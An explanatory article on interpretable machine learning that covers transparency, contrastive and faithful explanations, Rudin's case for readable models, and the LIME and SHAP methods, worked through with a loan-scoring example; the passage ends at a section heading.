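# What people learn from inspecting machine learning models, and the limits of explanation

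## What does it mean to understand a machine learning decision?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases to predict new ones. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People who act on these predictions or are affected by them often want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Research on this question is called explainable artificial intelligence or interpretable machine learning. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) traces interest in transparent data-driven algorithms to at least the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by specialists.

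A lender might want to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its records for each past borrower contain a few features, which are the inputs the model uses: the average age of the borrower's accounts, the number of late payments, and the debt ratio (debt as a percentage of available credit). The records also contain a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which is whether the borrower repaid. The features and labels together make up the training data. Training chooses the numbers inside the function, called its parameters, so that the outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. The prediction is usually written *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the features of one case and θ is the parameters fixed by training.

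Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that training produces this scorecard, on which a higher score means a likelier repayment:

score = 80 + 2 × (account age in years) − 10 × (late payments) − 0.5 × (debt ratio in per cent)

An applicant with accounts six years old on average, two late payments and a debt ratio of 40% scores 80 + 12 − 20 − 20 = 52. The lender approves at 60 and above, so it refuses the loan. The score is the prediction and the refusal is the decision. Somebody at the lender chose the cut-off of 60, presumably by weighing the losses from bad loans against the profit from good ones, rather than the model learning it in training. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" is therefore asking both how the score came about and why 52 was not enough.

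Real credit scoring can resemble this toy example. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a method that also adds up weighted features, and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

### Available but unreadable

If the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network of a billion parameters, an engineer can still print every number in it. But a person who did one multiplication a second, using each parameter once, would need about 32 years to work out a single applicant's score, and would end up with the same score the computer gave, without a reason for it. The individual numbers are also harder to interpret. Each number in the scorecard has its own meaning, such as "a late payment subtracts ten points", but most numbers in the network multiply an intermediate quantity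 that blends many features, so the effect of a late payment depends on everything else in the application.

Sokol and Flach adopt computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two sources of opacity: a system may be proprietary, or it may be too complex for any human to comprehend. People call both kinds of system black boxes. If a lender keeps a four-number scorecard secret, the lender can understand it but applicants can't. Publishing the scorecard would solve that problem, but publishing the billion parameters of a complex model would help very little. Sokol and Flach add that the second kind of opacity comes in degrees, depending on what the observer already knows.

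They also distinguish transparency from understanding, using decision trees of different sizes as an example. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. A reader can see every part of a tree with thousands of branches and still have no idea how it works.

### One word for several things

Lipton informally defines transparency as some understanding of how a model works. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to read how it reaches its output. An explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and it can come from the model itself or from another source.

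Lipton's paper became a standard reference because it separated transparency into parts that people had been treating as one. The part that applies to the whole model is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The scorecard passes this test easily. Lipton warns that the test depends on a model's size rather than its type, so a linear model with many features, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

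*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. The "minus ten" for a late payment seems to, but such weights depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, "minus ten" describes late payments only when combined with the scorecard's other two features, and adding income might change it.

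Another kind, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

Post-hoc explanation differs from all of these because a separate method produces it after training, as a sentence, a picture, or a set of similar past cases. It may give useful information without showing how the model works. Lipton points out that people offer only this kind of interpretability, since the way they decide and the way they explain may be quite distinct. He does not mean this as a recommendation, and notes that admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination.

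His larger criticism is that researchers were using "interpretability" for several different goals, often without saying which. Some wanted reasons to trust a model, and some wanted clues to causes. Others wanted to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed, to give human decision-makers more useful information, or to check for fairness. A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. The loan scorecard is as readable as a model can be, but it cannot show whether late payments cause default or merely accompany it. A borrower can also raise the score by asking for a larger credit line, which lowers the debt ratio but does not change the ability to repay. Reading the model shows what it computes, but we need other evidence to tell whether the computation reflects anything in the world.

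### When people need an explanation, and which one

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They do not think every system needs it. People accept computers sorting mail by postal code without explanation because mistakes do little harm, and they accept aircraft collision avoidance systems because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in use.

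Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when a problem is incompletely specified. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified and reasoned with, as in an estimate of a missile's position. Incompleteness means that the formula leaves out something that matters. A lender may want its scores to be fair but have no definition of fairness exact enough to program. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drug. In such cases, accuracy doesn't measure what people are worried about, and an explanation may reveal the gap. Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretations when the quantity optimised in training differs from what they care about in use.

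The argument is persuasive about why accuracy is not enough, but less so about whether an explanation will fill the gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. A more precise definition of the goal, where someone can write one, may fill the gap better than an explanation.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. For example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", in which case "because she was hot" is a good answer. If they mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning",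 the same answer is useless, because being hot would explain either action.

The refused applicant might have any of these foils in mind:

- *Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?* The score fell eight points short. One late payment fewer would have brought it to 62.
- *Why me, when it approved my neighbour?* The neighbour has the same account age and the same two late payments but a debt ratio of 20%, and scores 62. The difference is debt.
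- *Why now, when it approved me last year?* Last year the accounts averaged five years and there was one late payment, with the same debt, which made exactly 60. The second late payment made the difference.

All three answers are correct and come from the same scorecard, but they point to different things. A contrastive answer is also usually shorter than a full one, because it only has to cover what differs between the two cases. However, the person explaining must find out or guess the foil. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think there isn't always one, because some why-questions come from plain curiosity and call for the whole causal chain. Most of Miller's evidence is also about people explaining things to other people. It is reasonable to infer that the same habits should govern explanations of software, and user studies in which "why not" questions were common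 give this some support.

The foil, like nearly everything else about an explanation, depends on who is asking. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, says designers should ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" His example is the "check engine" light. A mechanic needs to know that the car's program detected an irregular fuel flow, while the driver needs to know to take the car to a garage.

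The developer of the loan model needs to know how it works in enough detail to find and repair a fault. The loan officer has less time and needs to know whether to doubt the score in a particular case. An officer who learns that late payments lowered the applicant's score by twenty points, and who knows that the applicant was in hospital when they fell due, can take the illness into account, which would not be possible from the score of 52 alone. The applicant needs reasons specific enough to dispute. If the lender counted a late payment that never happened, the applicant can object to it only if the explanation mentions late payments, and some legal systems now grant a right to reasons of this sort. An auditor looking for discrimination cares less about one refusal than about the pattern over thousands. A scientist also needs to connect what the model computes to what the field already knows.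 Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that without this connection, a claimed discovery is only a list of numbers and fits without context.

The applicant wants a *local* explanation, which covers a single decision, while the auditor and the scientist mostly want a *global* one, which covers the model's behaviour over all cases. The scorecard's global explanation also provides the local one. Each late payment lowers any applicant's score by ten points, so this applicant's two late payments lowered theirs by twenty. In a neural network, a late payment may matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for the next, so an accurate explanation of one refusal can be wrong as a description of the model's overall behaviour.

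### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the network's score for the applicant actually depended on a postcode. A second program, trained on loan officers' past refusal letters, gives the reason as "two recent late payments". The applicant and the officer both find this convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The explanation in the letter is plausible but unfaithful. They suggest this may be the worst combination when a judge relies on a prediction about reoffending and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

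People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model works just by examining the explanation more closely. If they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not have needed one. Even if people make better decisions with the explanation, that does not show it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

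Miller allows that a more convincing explanation might sometimes be better than one more likely to be true, when the aim is to win a person's trust and the explanation leads them to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because it sets the interests of the system giving the explanation against those of the person receiving it. The second position is much safer for decisions about credit or liberty, because a person persuaded by an unfaithful explanation has no way of noticing that it is unfaithful.

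An explanation simplifies the model, so it won't match the model for some inputs. Because perfect faithfulness is unrealistic, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and cases. They apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be readable. Researchers had treated attention, a component of language networks that gives some words more weight than others, as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

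### A dispute over definitions

Researchers do not agree on what the basic terms mean. Broniatowski uses "interpretation" for what an output means to the person deciding and "explanation" for the mechanism behind it. Gambhir and colleagues (June 2026) nearly reverse these definitions. They use "interpretability" for the inner structure of a model and "explainability" for its connection with scientific knowledge, though they say it is an open question whether these are good definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and borrows Lipton's three levels of transparency, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" for an open path from input to output, whereas Lipton meant the training procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers also confuse faithfulness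 with a different property, whether a language model's answer sticks to what the user supplied.

Much of this is a matter of terminology, but some of it affects what a claim commits anyone to. Suppose the lender advertises its model as interpretable. Under the physicists' definition, one would check the claim by examining the model's structure. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, so checking the claim under that definition would mean asking the applicants. "Explainable" can mean even less. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines explainability as the ability to provide an after-the-fact reason for an output, a standard that the letter about late payments would meet. The paper credits its own system with insight because the system generates justifications,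 but it does not evaluate their quality.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes a stricter condition that applies whichever vocabulary one prefers. A check on an explanation must be able to refute it, since otherwise almost anything could count as an explanation. If the letter attributes the decision to two late payments, someone must be able to delete them from the application, run the model again, and see whether the score changes.

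## Can a model be built so that people can read it?

The lender's scorecard needs no separate explanation, because anyone who has its four numbers can redo the sum. But it is crude, since the tenth late payment changes an applicant's score by exactly as much as the first. Point-scoring systems, rule lists and generalized additive models are attempts to fit the data better while remaining readable. All three work on tabular data, which has one row per case and one named feature per column.

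### Points and rules

A point-scoring system is a short list of conditions, each worth a small whole number of points. Physicians have developed hundreds of them by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when the Burgess parole score gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents one that an algorithm called RiskSLIM fitted to data, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes a point away from anyone aged 40 or over. The total converts to a risk:

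| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a predicted risk of 26.9%.

The hard part is choosing the points. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

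average logistic loss + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

Logistic loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. The number λ is the penalty for each term, so a feature gets points only if it lowers the loss by at least λ. With 20 candidate features there are 21<sup>20</sup> ways to assign the points, roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the algorithm needs mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but Rudin reports that the resulting models tend not to be accurate.

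A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
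4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the fraction of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. Older methods add conditions one at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 where five would do as well. CORELS can prove that no other list does better on the measure it minimises, and it did so for the Florida data in under a minute.

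### Curves that add up

Thresholds are blunt. RiskSLIM's score separates a release at 24 from one at 25, but treats 25 and 39 alike. A generalized additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability *p* of "yes". The baseline is *b*<sub>0</sub>, and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the curve that turns the value of feature *j* into a contribution. The link function *g* converts the probability to a scale where contributions can be added without the probability falling below 0 or rising above 1. The usual choice is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Linear models and scoring systems are special cases of this formula (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021). In the RiskSLIM table, each point adds 1 to the log-odds, which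 multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

An invented hospital model predicts the risk of death from an infection. Its baseline is −2.1 in log-odds, a risk of about 11%. For an 85-year-old patient, the age curve adds 0.35 and a finding on the chest X-ray adds 0.5. If everything else contributes nothing, the total is −2.1 + 0.35 + 0.5 = −1.25, or about 22%. The doctor can see that the X-ray counted for more than age. She can also edit a single term, whereas a neural network has no single place to make that edit. If she learns that one hospital recorded the X-ray finding carelessly, she can set its term to zero, which lowers this patient's total to −1.75, or about 15%, and leaves every other curve unchanged.

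*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to fit the curves. One uses splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces, with a penalty for too much bending. The other builds each curve from small decision trees that each use only one feature. The curves start flat, each new tree corrects some of the remaining error, and the trees for a feature add up to a curve with many small steps. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients. The spread of the results gives error bars, so a reader can see where a curve is based on too few cases to be reliable.

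Some effects depend on two features together. The extended model adds a term for selected pairs:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

A pair term is drawn as a heat map instead of a curve. The method fits the single curves first, ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error, and keeps the top few. In a model of pneumonia deaths with 46 features, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. These terms improve accuracy but make the model somewhat harder to read. Once the model has a heat map for age and the X-ray finding, the age curve alone no longer gives the effect of age.

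### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that decisions with high stakes should use models like these rather than a black box with a second model to explain it. Her main reason is that the second model cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group his case is in. Even a second model that agrees almost perfectly can misrepresent how the black box works. Age and criminal record correlate with race, so an explanatory model could use race to reproduce the outputs of a black box that uses only age and record.

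Her other reasons are practical. Judges have to combine the score with things they know that are not in the database. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and that they would if they could read the model. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of questionnaires will contain an error. The Florida rule list needs only age, sex and prior offences, and Rudin reports that the two models have similar prediction error rates on the Broward County data.

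COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests a model that people could read if they were allowed to see it. The rule list is therefore evidence that most of the 130 inputs were unnecessary, but not that a short list can match the best complex model.

Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, which required entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize. She also draws on her earlier work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when it could read the results, find mistakes in the data and correct them.

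She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately in a readable form. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Watson and Rudin have little to disagree about when a readable model predicts as well as a black box, so the importance of their dispute depends on how often the black box predicts better.

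### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin has a general reason for thinking that good readable models are common. It rests on the Rashomon effect, which takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In statistics, the term means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. One can define the set of near-best models by a tolerance ε:

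*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

*F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is the average loss and *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 31%.

The argument is that a finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so the set of near-best models is often large. If the models in a large set also differ a good deal in their predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function that is nearly as accurate. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often score about the same on a dataset although their formulas have little in common, as one would expect if the set were large.

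Rudin offers this as a hypothesis, rightly I think. A very large set of models can still contain no simple ones, for example when the outcome depends on many features jointly. The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee finding one.

Two models that are each wrong about 300 people in 1,000 can disagree on up to 600 of them. Whether a person is refused a loan may then depend on which of two equally good models the lender happened to pick, even if the lender can explain that model clearly.

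### What readability costs in accuracy

Whether a gap in accuracy is large depends on how much there was to gain. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is usually unknown, so researchers often estimate it using the error of a flexible machine learning model. Liang reports that, by this standard, simple economic models are close to complete in several tasks, such as predicting what people will pay for a lottery ticket with two possible prizes.

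The same calculation works for a second task that Caruana and colleagues studied, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression reached 0.752, the additive model with pairs 0.7833 and boosted trees 0.7835. If 1 − AUC is the error and boosted trees are the best achievable, logistic regression is 89% complete and the additive model more than 99%.

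That result comes from one dataset. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found "no strict trade-off". Black boxes are therefore not the only models that can be accurate, though additive models may still be less accurate on particular datasets.

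Later comparisons do find that readable models can perform worse, by widely varying amounts. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weighs all classes equally, on seven datasets. Logistic regression scores 0.015 lower than XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, on one dataset and 0.616 lower on another. On the second dataset, a single decision tree scores only 0.042 lower than XGBoost, so most of the loss came from using a straight-line model rather than from readability as such. The comparison did not include additive models.

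Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, found a "clear tradeoff" between accuracy and readability among 16 existing models on 65 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many tables, predicted best but was among the hardest to read. It passed 17% of the readability tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression. A language model took these tests by answering questions about each model from a printed description, so the results are weak evidence about human readers. Singh and colleagues then had coding agents invent new models. One variant of an additive model almost matched TabPFN's accuracy ranking and passed 71% of the tests, which suggests that the tradeoff existed partly because people had not yet thought of better models.

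Black-box models have improved too. In mid-2025, conventional neural networks and boosted trees led the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. Pre-trained networks like TabPFN lead the 2026 standings in *TabAbax* (2026). The developer's own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), puts the model's strongest version more than 200 Elo points ahead of any model outside the TabPFN family. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about three in four comparisons. But Elo ignores the margin of each win, so a model could earn this lead by being only slightly better on most datasets.

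Rudin claimed in 2018 that, on tabular data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between interpretable models and more complex ones. The complex models are now stronger than the ones she had in mind, but her claim probably still holds for many tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on many features in combination. For a given table, it is sensible to fit both kinds of model and compare their performance, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

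*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking varied from dataset to dataset, which makes it hard to choose among the methods.

### When a readable form is hard to read

Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle seven items at once, plus or minus two. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues call it small. They would show a doctor all the graphs in a scrollable list, sorted by importance. She could check any one graph, but she could not keep all 56 in mind or work out a prediction from them in her head. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. Models that choose among several outcomes are harder to read, because each outcome may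 need its own set of curves. Ten possible diagnoses and 46 features would make 460 curves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only "if they are adequately simple".

Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose a model includes body weight and waist size, rescaled so that the two numbers are nearly equal for everyone. These three versions then give almost the same predictions:

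- 0.6 × weight + 0 × waist
- 0.3 × weight + 0.3 × waist
- 1.0 × weight − 0.4 × waist

A reader of the last version would conclude that a larger waist lowers the risk. If he set the weight term to zero, the remaining model would indeed predict this. The same danger exists in real cases. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several algorithms for fitting additive models and found that they revealed different insights. Each set of curves accurately describes its own model, but a doctor who wants to learn about the disease should fit more than one model.

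A term is also only as informative as its input. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, because hospital staff entered zero when they had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so the flat curve in that range is not evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. Similarly, a lender's model remains additive if the lender adds a score bought from an outside agency, but an applicant who learns that this score lowered her total by twelve points still does not know why the agency gave it to her.

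### Images, sound and language

This last problem is worst when the inputs are pixels, sound samples or words. An additive model of photographs would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and moving the camera slightly would change every pixel's brightness. One sample of a sound recording means nothing without the samples around it. The effect of "good" in a film review depends on whether "not" comes before it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) accordingly excludes images and natural language from the claim that readability need not reduce accuracy, and limits that claim to tabular data.

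Rudin accepts that deep networks perform far better on images, but thinks people can build some readability into them. Her example is a bird-identification network that, during training, picks out typical parts of the training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The similarities determine the answer, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learned its own measure of similarity, so a reader who sees two heads matched cannot tell whether the network matched them by colour, shape or background.

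Concept bottleneck models use named ideas in place of picture fragments. They work in two stages:

1. A neural network looks at an X-ray and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "fluid around the lung" or "enlarged heart".
2. A simple model, which may be additive, predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone.

Training requires people to label the concepts in many images, as well as the diagnosis. A radiologist can then see which concepts led to the prediction. If she thinks the score for fluid is wrong, she can correct it and get a new diagnosis. But she cannot read the first stage, so she still doesn't know why the network predicted fluid.

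The scores may also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose that sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. If both stages train together, the network may come to score fluid at 0.93 on portable images and 0.91 on others. The radiologist reads both scores as "fluid present", but the second stage can use the difference to predict a worse outcome. When she changes 0.91 to 1.00 because she is certain about the fluid, she may also unknowingly give the second stage a signal that the patient was too ill to leave his bed.

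Training the stages separately removes the pressure to encode extra information, although a graded score can still vary with things other than the concept. Passing on only "yes" or "no" leaves much less room for such information. But this tends to reduce accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the diagnosis depends on, which makes leakage tempting to tolerate. One can test for leakage by training a flexible model to predict the diagnosis from the concept labels that people supplied. If the bottleneck model predicts clearly better than that model, it must be using information that its concepts do not name.

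## How is a decision explained when the model cannot be read?

A lender that uses a neural network to decide on loans can still explain a refusal by running a second procedure on the trained network. Some of these procedures need only the network's outputs. Others also need its internal activity or its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

The results are easier to judge on a network whose behaviour is known. Suppose the lender's network predicts a 50% risk of default for anyone with both an income below $30,000 and a debt ratio above 35%, and zero for everyone else. The lender does not know this rule. Half of applicants have incomes that low, 40% have debt ratios that high, and the two are unrelated. The lender accepts risks up to 20%. An applicant with an income of $27,000 and a debt ratio of 40% has a predicted risk of 50%, so the lender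 refuses her.

### A simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly a straight line close to one case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case. For a text, this means deleting words, and for a photograph, greying out patches. For a loan application, one can vary the numbers.
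2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a short linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

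*f* is the black box, *x* is the case and *z* runs over the altered copies. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of words or patches in the explanation. The weight is π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows.

Somebody has to choose *D* and σ, and the answer can depend heavily on the choice. To see this in the loan case, hold the applicant's income at $27,000 and vary only her debt ratio. For simplicity, count all copies within a certain range equally and ignore the rest. The fitted lines then have these slopes:

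| Debt ratios counted as near | Added risk per extra point of debt |
|---|---|
| 38% to 42% | 0 |
| 30% to 50% | 2.8 points |
| 20% to 60% | 1.8 points |

Each line is the best fit to its own neighbourhood. A loan officer who saw the first line would conclude that debt made no difference, although the applicant would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 34%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and showing users the result. That would expose a poor fit, but it would not expose the problem here, because the misleading line fits its narrow neighbourhood perfectly.

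LIME also generates the copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Some behaviour can't be expressed as a list of present and absent image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

A LIME coefficient therefore describes how the output varies, on average, across a neighbourhood that somebody chose. People often mistake it for the rule the network applied. In the loan case, that rule has two thresholds, which a linear model cannot show for any choice of σ.

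### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to individual predictions under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for this applicant and the average prediction.

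The calculation starts with the expected prediction when only some features are known. With no features known, the expected risk is the average over all applicants. Half have low income, 40% of those also have high debt, and applicants with both have a 50% risk, so the average is 10%. If only an applicant's low income is known, she has a 40% chance of also having high debt, so her expected risk is 20%. If only her high debt is known, her expected risk is 25%, and if both are known, it is 50%.

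How much income adds depends on when it becomes known. If it comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and debt then adds 30 points. If debt comes first, debt adds 15 points and income then raises the risk from 25% to 50%. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- income: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points
- debt: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points

The two sum to 40 points, the whole rise from 10% to 50%. For any number of features, the formula is

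φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. There are *n* features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

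Lundberg and Lee justify this formula by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also show that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if one replaces its distance weights with a particular formula and drops the complexity penalty. The regression can estimate the values from a sample of feature subsets, which saves computation because 20 features already have more than a million subsets.

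The theorem determines how to divide the credit, but not what the shares can be used for. In the loan case, neither feature raises the risk by itself, because the network reacts only to the combination, but the figures 17.5 and 22.5 do not show this. They also do not predict what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. With an income of $30,000, her risk would fall to zero, a drop of 50 points rather than 17.5.

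An explanation can also overstate a factor's effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which men with good credit have a 90% chance of approval, women with good credit 18%, men with bad credit 4.5% and women with bad credit 0%. If the four groups are equally common, the average chance is about 28%, and gender accounts for about 10.7 points of the gap between that average and the chance for a woman with bad credit. But a man with bad credit has a chance only 4.5 points higher than hers.

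Shapley values also don't reliably show which features a lender could drop. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which each feature influences the next and only the last directly influences the outcome. Once the last feature is known, the earlier ones add no information about the outcome, but they can still receive positive Shapley values because they are informative when the last one is missing.

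### What to put in place of a missing feature

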